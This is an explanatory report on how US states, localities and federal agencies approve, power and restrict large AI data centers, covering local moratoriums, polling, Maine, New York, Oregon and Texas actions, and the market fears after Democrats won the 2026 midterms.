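# The Democratic midterm victory, data-center regulation and the AI stock sell-off of November 2026

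## How AI data centers are approved, powered and paid for

On 3 November 2026, the Democratic Party won both chambers of the US Congress and several governorships. Two days later, the shares of companies that build, equip or rent out AI data centers fell steeply, and most news reports attributed the fall to fear that Democrats would slow construction. Whether that explanation is right depends on who can stop a data center, at what stage, and who loses money when one opens late.

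A data center is a building full of computers. This section covers the largest ones, which companies build to train and run AI. Project Bolt, a proposal in Pennsylvania, could put 18 buildings on 700 acres at a cost of $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Planners measure such sites by the power they draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. For comparison, the reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft would produce 0.8 GW.

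A developer who wants to build a one-gigawatt data center campus on farmland outside a small town needs approval from several bodies, because no single office in the United States can approve the whole project. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists a local land authority, building and fire officials, an electric utility and several state agencies, many of them working at the same time. Details differ from state to state, but responsibilities are generally divided in a similar way.

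### Land and zoning

The town or county decides what can be built on the land. Before the boom, most local codes didn't mention data centers, according to UC Davis, so officials treated them as ordinary industrial or commercial buildings. If existing zoning allows the project, local staff may be able to approve it, and in Utah it generally needs no public hearing. Farmland usually needs rezoning, which local officials decide on after a hearing, and this gives opponents their best chance to fight the project. Law360's *How Attorneys Get Data Centers Built Off The Beaten Path* describes how some developers look for remote sites where they can skip that process.

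A county can also temporarily stop considering data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of them in the country, began a 12-month pause in November 2026. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that the county's supervisors also paused approvals for electrical substations, without which a finished data center has no power.

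A campus already under construction is usually safe from local action. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted projects with valid building permits and complete applications from its 150-day pause, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026). Governors normally have no vote on zoning, but legislatures can move zoning power away from local governments. Utah, for example, has a state development authority that makes its own land-use decisions inside its project areas.

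### Electricity

The campus can buy power from the grid or generate its own. To use the grid, it needs interconnection, the approval to connect a large user. The utility or regional grid operator first studies whether the lines can carry the new load and what upgrades the load would require.

State utility regulators set many of the terms for data centers. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September 2026 the Texas regulator dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and extended developers' deadlines for switching on their data centers.

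The federal role is still in dispute. In June, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, warned that the agency would impose solutions if grid operators did not fix how they handle large users (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia. PJM had wanted to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, PJM had made a new proposal to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

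A data center campus can wait a long time for power even if no politician opposes it. The risk of delay remains after construction, because the building can't be used until the utility connects it.

That wait is one reason developers put gas turbines next to their data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service, some developers have reported that generating their own power is faster because it avoids certain regulatory steps required of utility-owned plants. The redevelopment of Homer City, Pennsylvania, would use 4.5 GW of turbines on site. States control the siting of most power plants, but the federal government licenses nuclear reactors and private hydropower dams, and a gas pipeline that forms part of the interstate system needs a certificate from FERC. Gas turbines also need air permits because they burn fuel.

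### Air, water and stormwater permits

The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a significant new source of pollution. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under federal rules. A data-center campus on grid power may need one only for its backup diesel generators. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and the state's regulator listed 184 such permits, the vast majority for backup engines.

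A gas plant large enough to run the whole campus faces a much heavier review. Utah requires at least 30 days of public comment on a draft permit, and air monitoring at the site can add about a year. Air permitting often takes longer than local approval and follows a separate schedule, according to Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes*, so a developer who buys land and starts work before getting the air permit can badly misjudge the risk.

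In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting developers pour foundations and lay wiring before they have a major air permit (Waters, 2026, *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*). This would save time but leave more half-built campuses dependent on a permit that a state could still withhold.

A data center may also need state review of its water supply, wastewater and muddy runoff from construction. A campus that uses the town's water and sewers often avoids direct state review of the first two, but runoff rules are harder to avoid. In Utah, a developer who disturbs an acre or more generally needs coverage under a standing stormwater permit, and gets it by filing a routine notice. A large site cannot lawfully break ground without this coverage, so an agency that stops granting it stops new sites, including ones that would run entirely on grid power.

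Filling a wetland may also require a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) found that dozens of data centers have skipped that kind of federal review since a court narrowed the reach of the Clean Water Act.

Governors have the most power at this stage because they direct or influence the agencies that issue the permits. Having started construction also protects a project least here. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) points out that a project cannot carry out work that needs an approval the state has stopped issuing. A campus with its walls up can be stuck without a turbine permit, while one that has barely started can carry on if it holds all its permits. Being under construction is therefore a decent but imperfect sign that a project is safe.

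### Tax exemptions, construction and chips

State legislatures write the tax exemptions, which commonly cover sales tax on computers and other equipment. Local governments may also reduce property taxes. Repealing an exemption would make the campus more expensive but would not stop it. A developer halfway through construction could owe tax on any equipment it had not yet bought, unless the new law protected existing deals.

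During construction, local building and fire officials inspect the work, and nobody may occupy the building until they sign off. The chips go in near the end. Their delivery needs no further permission from the town or state, but supply is a problem. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identified 40 campuses due in 2027 and warned that the next shortage could be of chips. Most of the campuses were more than half finished and had cooling and electrical equipment installed.

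Congress has a small role in data-center regulation under current law. The Congressional Research Service found no federal requirement that applies to every project. Congress could create one, or impose a national pause, but President Trump supports the buildout and could veto either. Allsup (2026) reported in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that developers had not received the help they wanted from Washington, and described a landscape more fractured than ever. A new governor therefore probably matters more than a new majority in Congress for a campus seeking permits in 2027.

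### Moratoriums, permit freezes and conditions

News reports use "moratorium" for several policies that work quite differently.

- A **moratorium** stops new approvals for a set time or until a stated event. Charlotte's 150-day pause is an example.
- A **permit freeze** tells one agency to stop issuing its permits and leaves other approvals open. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Texas's Republican governor ordered a freeze in September 2026.
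- **Conditions** are terms that a developer can meet and then build, such as paying for grid upgrades.

The labels overlap in practice. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) calls New York's order a moratorium, and DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls Oregon's freeze a de facto one. The term is reasonable for projects that still need the frozen permit, but the freeze doesn't affect projects that already have it.

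Timing and geography also limit moratoriums. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Barkin and colleagues work, checked local moratoriums against individual projects. It found that most don't apply to those projects, because of the site, the permit or the timeline, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm sells data-center forecasts to investors and has defended a bullish one, so it may have an interest in this finding, but checking individual projects gives better evidence than counting laws.

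Conditions on new data centers mostly change how much they cost. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to supply or buy the new power generation they need and to pay for the upgrades needed to deliver it. The pledge is voluntary, but its language has appeared in more than 18 state bills, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who want conditions than about those who want a pause, because a developer can redesign its cooling or fund a power line and then proceed. Conditions can still take time to meet, and an expensive enough one would work like a ban. But the conditions Barkin and colleagues list, such as water studies and paying for infrastructure, look manageable for most large companies.

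### Where the money goes

Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are very large cloud companies that build their own data centers. They can draw on income from their big existing businesses in advertising, software or retail. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that rent out AI computing power and borrow heavily to do so.

Both spend on land, buildings and machines, which accountants class as capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. This spending becomes revenue for chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, memory makers such as Micron and SK Hynix, and manufacturers of turbines and cooling equipment. Utilities earn money from the power they sell and the lines they build, and lenders collect interest. Many technology companies also lease sites from developers, who borrow against the promised rent. Ontiveros and colleagues put the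 leases signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion by mid-October.

All of these businesses depend on the campus having "somewhere to plug in" (Sunny K S, 2026, *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100*). If the site is a year late, orders for chips, memory and turbines may be too. Chipmakers would lose less if chips were the scarce item, because they could sell the delayed customer's allotment to someone whose building was ready.

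Delay affects the two kinds of buyer very differently. For example, a hypothetical neocloud borrows $10 billion at 9% interest to buy chips, which it expects to rent out for $3 billion a year. If the building opens six months late, the company owes $450 million in interest for that period and misses $1.5 billion in revenue. Meanwhile, its chips lose value as better ones come out. It has little other income to cover the shortfall, its customer may have a right to cancel, and its next lender will probably want a higher rate.

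Now take a hyperscaler whose existing businesses bring in $100 billion of cash a year and which plans $80 billion of capital expenditure. Investors watch its free cash flow:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital expenditure

Under the original plan, free cash flow this year is $20 billion. If permit delays push $10 billion of spending into the following year, it rises to $30 billion. The company loses time and future revenue, and its cash flow doesn't improve if it has already paid for the equipment, but it is in no danger of missing an interest payment. If its share price fell on news of a delay, the main reason would have to be lower expectations for later growth.

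### The case against data centers and the case for them

Electricity bills are a central complaint. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a Department of Energy study projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Meeting that demand will require new power plants and transmission lines, and residents fear they will pay for them. One 67-mile line in Maryland is going ahead partly because data centers will need more power than PJM had expected. Consumer advocates say a data center next to its own power plant may still use the wider grid without paying for it. Others say it does not use the grid and so owes nothing.

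Residents also object to noise, the loss of farmland and the water used for cooling. Pollution from gas turbines is a greater concern where the air is already bad. In Memphis, Tennessee, neighbors of a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI set up their own monitoring, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued. Reliable totals for these harms are hard to find, and Brookings notes that estimates vary greatly because companies don't release the data.

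The last set of complaints is about the bargain itself: the developer gets a tax break, and the finished building needs few permanent staff.

The industry responds that data centers bring investment, construction work and tax revenue to places that want them. Project Bolt, priced at $15 billion, shows how much investment a single community can be offered. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told Mollman that jobs and local tax revenue can make life more affordable for residents (*AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, 2026). *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) records similar claims about growth and the tax base.

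How well that answers residents' concerns depends on the deal. Data centers do create construction jobs, but these end when the building opens, and a county that waives most of the tax collects little of the revenue. Non-disclosure agreements have often kept residents from judging the terms, although Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop these agreements.

Supporters also argue that the country needs the computing power and risks ceding AI leadership to China without it. The benefits they describe would be spread across the whole economy, but the turbines and power lines are near people's homes. Fortune (2026) accepts that the local grievances are legitimate but describes "a thousand local objections, each individually reasonable" as a national constraint.

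## How local opposition became state policy, 2025 to October 2026

Towns and counties began restricting data centers well before any state did. They mostly used moratoriums, which a council can pass quickly while it works out permanent rules. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a survey of local pauses on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage, found that most last six to 12 months. A few places in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mining in 2018, but data-center moratoriums remained rare through 2023. Adoptions sped up in 2025 and surged in early 2026, as developers proposed campuses in communities that had no zoning rules for them.

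### Local moratoriums

Georgia was an early center of opposition. Several of its local governments passed moratoriums in 2025 and more followed in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Coweta County, for example, stopped new projects for 180 days. Prince George's County, Maryland, passed a six-month pause in September 2025.

Some temporary pauses became permanent bans. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes how Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned any larger than 12,500. That limit is smaller than most supermarkets, so it rules out every large AI data center. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

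In August 2026, the law firm McGuireWoods also cited an estimate that local restrictions had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. That figure was already circulating in 2025, so it probably describes the early fights better than the situation in August 2026. It also doesn't separate permanently blocked projects from delayed ones.

Counts of local moratoriums vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 in a report of 29 July 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development*. In August, McGuireWoods put the number of local governments with bans or restrictions at more than 100. A headline in The Information gives a figure of more than 300 bans and moratoriums (*The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*). On 10 September, GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings,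 listed 632 jurisdictions (Adhikari, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, 2026).

The counts of moratoriums, taken six weeks apart, differ by a factor of almost 12 partly because the counters used different methods and some included permanent bans. GatherGov searches the agendas and minutes of thousands of local governments, so it can find moratoriums in small towns that a think tank would miss. It also has a commercial reason to show that these meetings matter.

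Growth is better measured by comparing counts from the same tracker over time. *Pausing Progress?*, from ACEC, a trade group for engineering firms, reports that Interconnected Capital's tracker listed 127 active restrictions, up about 9% from 116 two weeks earlier. By 5 August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

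Few of these restrictions delayed projects. Barkin and colleagues estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW under restriction faced delay. The spread of moratoriums is therefore better evidence of what voters wanted than of how much construction had stopped.

### What the polls found

Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026, which asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the US. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor.

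Opposition was higher among Democrats, but most Republicans were opposed too. The tables published by Gallup (2026) give these answers by party:

| Answer | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly or somewhat favor | 34% | 24% | 23% |
| Somewhat oppose | 24% | 26% | 19% |
| Strongly oppose | 39% | 48% | 56% |

Opposition to local data centers was 63% among Republicans and 75% among Democrats. The gap in strong opposition was wider, at 17 points. A politician in either party could oppose a local data center without going against most of their voters.

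A second poll suggests that opposition grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between 16 June and 19 July somewhat or strongly opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Majorities in both parties were opposed, including 69% of Democrats.

Annenberg's March figure is 22 points below Gallup's for the same month, perhaps partly because Gallup's question mentioned AI. Exact levels of opposition are therefore uncertain, but the 12-point rise is more convincing because Annenberg was comparing its own surveys. The share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%, which suggests that opinion changed more about data centers than about AI.

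Gallup's question also didn't mention jobs, tax revenue or payments to residents. It measured people's first reaction to a data center nearby, and some opponents might accept one on good enough terms.

### The state bills that failed

State legislators took up the idea in early 2026. By late July, at least 15 states had considered a statewide moratorium, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's report. The minimum data-center size covered by the bills was 1 megawatt in Virginia, 5 in South Carolina, 50 in South Dakota and 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in New York. The Vermont bill would have lasted until July 2030.

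Several state bills to temporarily ban data centers did not advance. A South Dakota Senate committee tabled one, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

Maine came closest to being the first state to pause large new data centers. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have prohibited state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. Unlike later permit freezes, the bill would have applied to local approvals as well as state ones.

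Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill and struggled to attract new investment (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). But she agreed that the state should study the effects of large data centers. The same day, she announced that she had signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs (Office of Governor Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

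Five days later the Maine House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, far short of the required two-thirds, as Budion reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (2026). The moratorium therefore failed because of a single project in one town, even though most members who voted still supported it.

Pennsylvania set conditions instead. Developers there must fund their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits. McGuireWoods reports that the governor called these the strictest guardrails in the nation.

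### New York's executive order

On 4 June 2026, the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The act would pause state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, though its sponsors had asked for three. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

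Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Instead, on 14 July she issued Executive Order No. 62, which made New York the first state with a statewide pause. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a member of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued. She still had not signed it when she won re-election in November.

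The order covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more, while the bill's threshold is 20 megawatts. A 40-megawatt project can therefore continue under the order but would have to stop if Hochul signed the bill.

Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Any project whose application the state had declared complete before 14 July is also exempt.

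The Department of Environmental Conservation must pause the remaining applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse or attach terms to after weighing the case. Local approvals continue, as do routine state approvals such as coverage under a standing water-discharge permit. Projects that need only these approvals can still proceed, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

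Suppose two developers each plan a 100-megawatt campus with gas turbines and applied for air permits in the spring. The state declared the first application complete on 10 July, so that project moves ahead, while the second waits because its developer had not yet submitted a required emissions study. A third developer, who plans to use grid power and needs no discretionary state permit, can build if the town agrees.

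The order has no end date. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact statement on data centers across the state, after public comment and a hearing. News reports generally gave the length as up to a year, which is Hochul's estimate, but the pause could last longer if the statement takes more than a year to finish.

**Legal basis.** The impact statement has a clear basis in the State Environmental Quality Review Act, as ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* (2026) explains. The governor's power to suspend permits while officials write the statement is less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists as open questions how far a governor can go by executive action, whether the order amounts to a new regulation made without the formal rulemaking process, and whether developers who have already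 invested heavily have a right to continue.

Hochul's case for the pause was mostly about cost and planning. In May 2026, the state's grid operator had pending requests for nearly 12 GW of data center load, more than 8 GW of it added in 2025. If utilities build for all of it and some of the data centers never open, other customers could have to pay for the unused equipment. The order therefore also directs state officials to consider making data centers pay for grid improvements upfront and contribute to an insurance pool.

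A pause helps with this only if officials use the time well. Two weeks after the order, Brookings argued that moratoriums need to come with data gathering, more transparency, and cooperation between legislators, companies and residents. New York at least gave its agencies specific work, including a white paper on connecting large users, due 12 February 2027.

### Oregon's permit freeze

Oregon had first tried placing conditions on data centers. A 2025 law made them more accountable for the cost of their electricity. The state says the law has already raised their rates by 29% and lowered rates for the other customers of Portland General Electric, a large utility (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*). In 2026, House Bill 4084 also suspended one property tax break for new data centers.

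In August 2026 Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat running for re-election, backed moratoriums set by local governments but maintained that the state had no authority to impose one itself. On 8 September she told state agencies to stop work on unapproved requests to lease, buy or cross state land for data centers, and called on the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027.

The land pause probably changed very little. Kotek's office said no state agency was considering a data center on state property at the time (The Corvallis Advocate, *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium*, 2026). Local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has most of its data centers in the state, doubted that the pause would slow construction there (OPB, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026).

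Kotek took a much more important step on 9 October, when she sent a letter directing the Department of Environmental Quality to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until 1 July 2027. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. This makes it harder for developers to avoid state review by using a town's sewers.

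OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) concluded that the letter would effectively pause most data center development in the state until the following summer. Kotek had used permits that a state agency already controlled to achieve much of what she had said she had no authority to order. She wrote that the pause would give her time to consider her advisory committee's recommendations and leave room for new laws in the 2027 session.

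The freeze has a fixed end date, which makes it easier to plan around than New York's, but it could affect large projects immediately. Amazon needs an air permit for a proposed site in Boardman, and the department was still reviewing the company's application when the letter arrived.

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, complained that Kotek had acted abruptly and without properly consulting workers, businesses or towns. Kellogg said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, and halt billions of dollars in investment. A nine-month pause would delay those jobs but eliminate them only if Amazon cancelled the projects or built elsewhere. The objection about consultation is stronger, because Kotek's advisory committee had not finished its work, and its September report contained preliminary findings and questions instead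 of the cost-benefit analysis she had asked for.

Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit that wanted a three-year moratorium, welcomed the freeze but said it was not enough without new laws. The group had made the letter public on 13 October, the day of the final debate in the governor's race. Kotek's Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, had repeatedly attacked her for supporting tax breaks for data centers. The timing of the freeze makes an electoral motive plausible, but Kotek had not announced it before the debate, which is odd if she meant it to win votes.

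### Trump's message to towns

President Trump supported rapid construction of data centers throughout. In August 2026 he was warning towns that were reluctant to accept them, but by October he was telling companies to pay those towns.

On 20 October, Trump told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout. The next day, he used social media to urge data center companies to "MAKE DEALS" with the towns that host them, and suggested a "dividend" for the community, individuals or both (The News International, *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities*, 2026). He said he had seen very unpopular data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck" (TechSpot, *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities*, 2026).

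Trump did not name an example. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) noted that he also gave no amount, no rules for who would qualify and no timetable. In the same post, he wrote that large new data centers were "mandated by me" to make their own electricity, according to Quasim's *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (2026). The voluntary White House pledge in March had let companies buy electricity as well as make it.

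Payments might still work in some places, and developers could afford them. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 10,000 residents would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $15 billion campus. Similarly, Hochul's order told a state agency to write guidance for towns on negotiating community funds that developers would pay into. But payments don't make turbines quieter or cleaner, and people who live just outside the town might get nothing.

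Trump's proposal was also much milder than what the Republican governor of Texas had done a month earlier, when he froze state permits in the country's largest data center market.

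## Texas before the vote: a Republican permit freeze and a Democratic promise of a moratorium

Virginia has more operating data centers than Texas, but Texas mattered more to investors because companies planned to build so much there. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is in the state. Texas was on pace to become the largest US data center market by 2030, according to Bisnow's *Gov. Abbott Eyes More Guardrails To Check Texas' Data Center Boom*.

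Some companies depended heavily on Texas. Morgan Stanley listed MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to the state, and thought power companies such as Vistra and NRG Energy could be vulnerable too. The investment firm Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave as companies that a moratorium could hurt. A developer with most of its sites in one state can't easily make up for a delay there by building elsewhere.

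Texas officials had courted data centers for years. In November 2025, when Google announced $40 billion of investment in the state, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By autumn 2026, while running for re-election, he had paused grid approvals and state permits for data centers. His Democratic opponent, state representative Gina Hinojosa, said this was not nearly enough.

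Both parties were appealing to voters who opposed data centers near them. A University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters, taken from 5 to 13 August 2026, found that 57% opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one.

### House Bill 2712 and the sales-tax exemption

In 2015, his first year as governor, Abbott signed House Bill 2712, which exempts qualifying large data center projects from sales and use tax on eligible purchases for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). An earlier law, House Bill 1223, already offered tax incentives to data centers that invested at least $200 million, according to The Texas Tribune. The 2015 law added a category for larger projects.

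The exemption is valuable because AI data centers are full of expensive equipment. At the state's 6.25% sales-tax rate, a developer that buys $10 billion of eligible chips and machinery saves $625 million. Companies also replace their chips every few years, so a 20-year exemption can cover several generations of them.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state would lose $3.2 billion in sales tax over two years, and Bisnow put the loss at nearly $8 billion by 2030. Repealing the exemption would probably raise less than these estimates, because some developers would build in another state or buy less. In July the state Comptroller's office told a Senate hearing that 138 facilities were tax-exempt, according to Hinojosa's campaign in *Texas Senate Hearing Reveals Abbott's Power to Defend Data Center Madness* (2026).

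Hinojosa blamed Abbott for the tax break, but she had once voted to adjust it. *Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*, in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that in her first year in the Texas House she supported House Bill 4038, which changed the definition of a "qualifying job" under the exemption. Her vote makes her a less consistent critic, although it was a much smaller step than creating the 20-year exemption, which the legislature did in House Bill 2712 before she was a member. By the summer of 2026 both candidates wanted to end the tax break.

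### The June letter and the July reply

Texas counties have little power over land use, so opponents of data centers had good reason to take their complaints to the state. Hill County, southwest of Dallas, passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026 and rescinded it after a lawsuit.

Abbott's first move came on 10 June, in a letter to two bodies that oversee electricity. The Public Utility Commission regulates the state's utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of its grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) lists three instructions:

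- The commission must make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need.
- It must begin to reduce residential customers' transmission costs by 31 July.
- The commission and ERCOT must send Abbott a joint memo by 17 July on what else they could do to protect households and small businesses.

He also promised to work with the legislature in 2027 on laws about water-efficient cooling, noise, distance from neighbors and the reporting of electricity and water use.

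The letter did not pause any projects. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*, judged that it did little to change current rules. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, already required the commission to revise, by the end of 2026, how it divides grid costs. Abbott used much stronger language on the campaign trail. At a stop in Bullard on 30 June, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, but none of his later orders imposed one.

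On 17 July the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied with a list of steps it had already taken. He wrote that more comprehensive regulation would need new legislation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. ERCOT also wanted lawmakers to expand the agencies' authority, Weber (2026) reported in *Texas energy agencies respond to governor's data center directive*.

Hinojosa argued that only new laws would protect Texans, and the agencies agreed that they needed more power. But she also wanted Abbott to stop data centers immediately by executive order, and it was unclear how far he could go without the legislature.

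### The August audit and the pause on grid connections

On 3 August, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid. No project could move forward until they finished, and they had to refuse a connection to any that failed to comply. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) sets out what each developer had to disclose:

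- tax breaks and other public money it received or expected;
- how much electricity it would use, and how much of that it would generate itself;
- how much water it would use, where the water would come from and how the cooling would work;
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors;
- who owned and controlled the project.

Checking the requests made sense. ERCOT was considering more than 474 GW of them, over five times its grid's record demand, and about 90% came from data centers. Developers are very unlikely to build all of that, and a grid operator that can't tell serious projects from speculative ones may plan the wrong power lines.

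ERCOT immediately paused its interconnection process in response to the order, as Thornton and Warner (2026) reported in *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit*. The pause included Batch Zero, a study of how to connect a large group of big power users. ERCOT had planned to issue classifications for the study on 7 August, but instead sought an exception from the commission at its meeting on 20 August, as the law firm Jones Day reported in *Texas pauses data center approvals for statewide audit* (2026).

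KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects. ERCOT later sought information from 465 large power users, so the audit may have been broader than the August report indicated.

The order did not affect data centers that were already operating, the law firm Linklaters noted in *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. It also left out the parts of Texas that ERCOT doesn't serve, where projects follow a different process, according to *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026). A campus that planned to generate all its own power didn't need ERCOT's approval.

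Developers also didn't know how long they would have to wait. Jones Day identified two questions that the order left open: whether the audit covered only the projects in Batch Zero or every project in the queue, and whether a project could proceed once it had passed its own audit. If it could, a well-prepared developer might lose only a few weeks. If every project had to wait for the whole audit, one slow applicant could hold up hundreds of others.

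Public Citizen's *Abbott's Latest Data Center Declaration Is a Faux Pause* criticized the lack of a timeline and called for a true moratorium. The group campaigns against data center development in Texas, but its complaint about timing was fair. Industry leaders praised the audit, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, and policy watchers wondered whether a measure the industry liked would slow it down. Industry leaders may also have praised the audit because a developer with land, money and customers benefits if weaker projects ahead of it in the queue are removed.

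### The September permit freeze

A developer could still avoid the August pause by putting gas turbines next to its data center. Abbott largely closed this loophole on 21 September, when he wrote to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits for turbines and backup generators, and stormwater permits for construction sites.

Abbott instructed that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until ERCOT finished its audit and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, finished a parallel one. He said TCEQ would need to consider the results when it decided on future permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). He also wrote that no other state agency should proceed with data center approvals until the results were available.

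Abbott told TCEQ to stop all permits, which should have prevented any large new site from starting work. As written, his order went further than New York's, which had let routine stormwater coverage continue.

Campuses that already had permits could keep building during the freeze, and local approvals continued. The letter set no end date, so the length of the freeze depended on two audits still under way.

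### Permits issued despite the freeze

TCEQ didn't fully carry out the order for the first month. On 19 October, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that studies the environmental effects of industrial development, published a search of the agency's records. They found 35 actions on data center permits since the freeze began. Inside Climate News gave the breakdown in an article reprinted as The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026):

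| What TCEQ did | Number |
|---|---|
| Fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it | 14 |
| Approved stormwater coverage for construction | 11 |
| Certified a project's emissions estimates | 7 |
| Issued public notice of an application | 3 |

Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, responded that "no permits have been approved" and that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. That is a reasonable answer for at least 17 of the 35 actions, because assigning an engineer or publishing a notice doesn't let anyone build. It also explains why TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval, which still needs a final decision, to three major projects on 22 September, the day after Abbott's letter.

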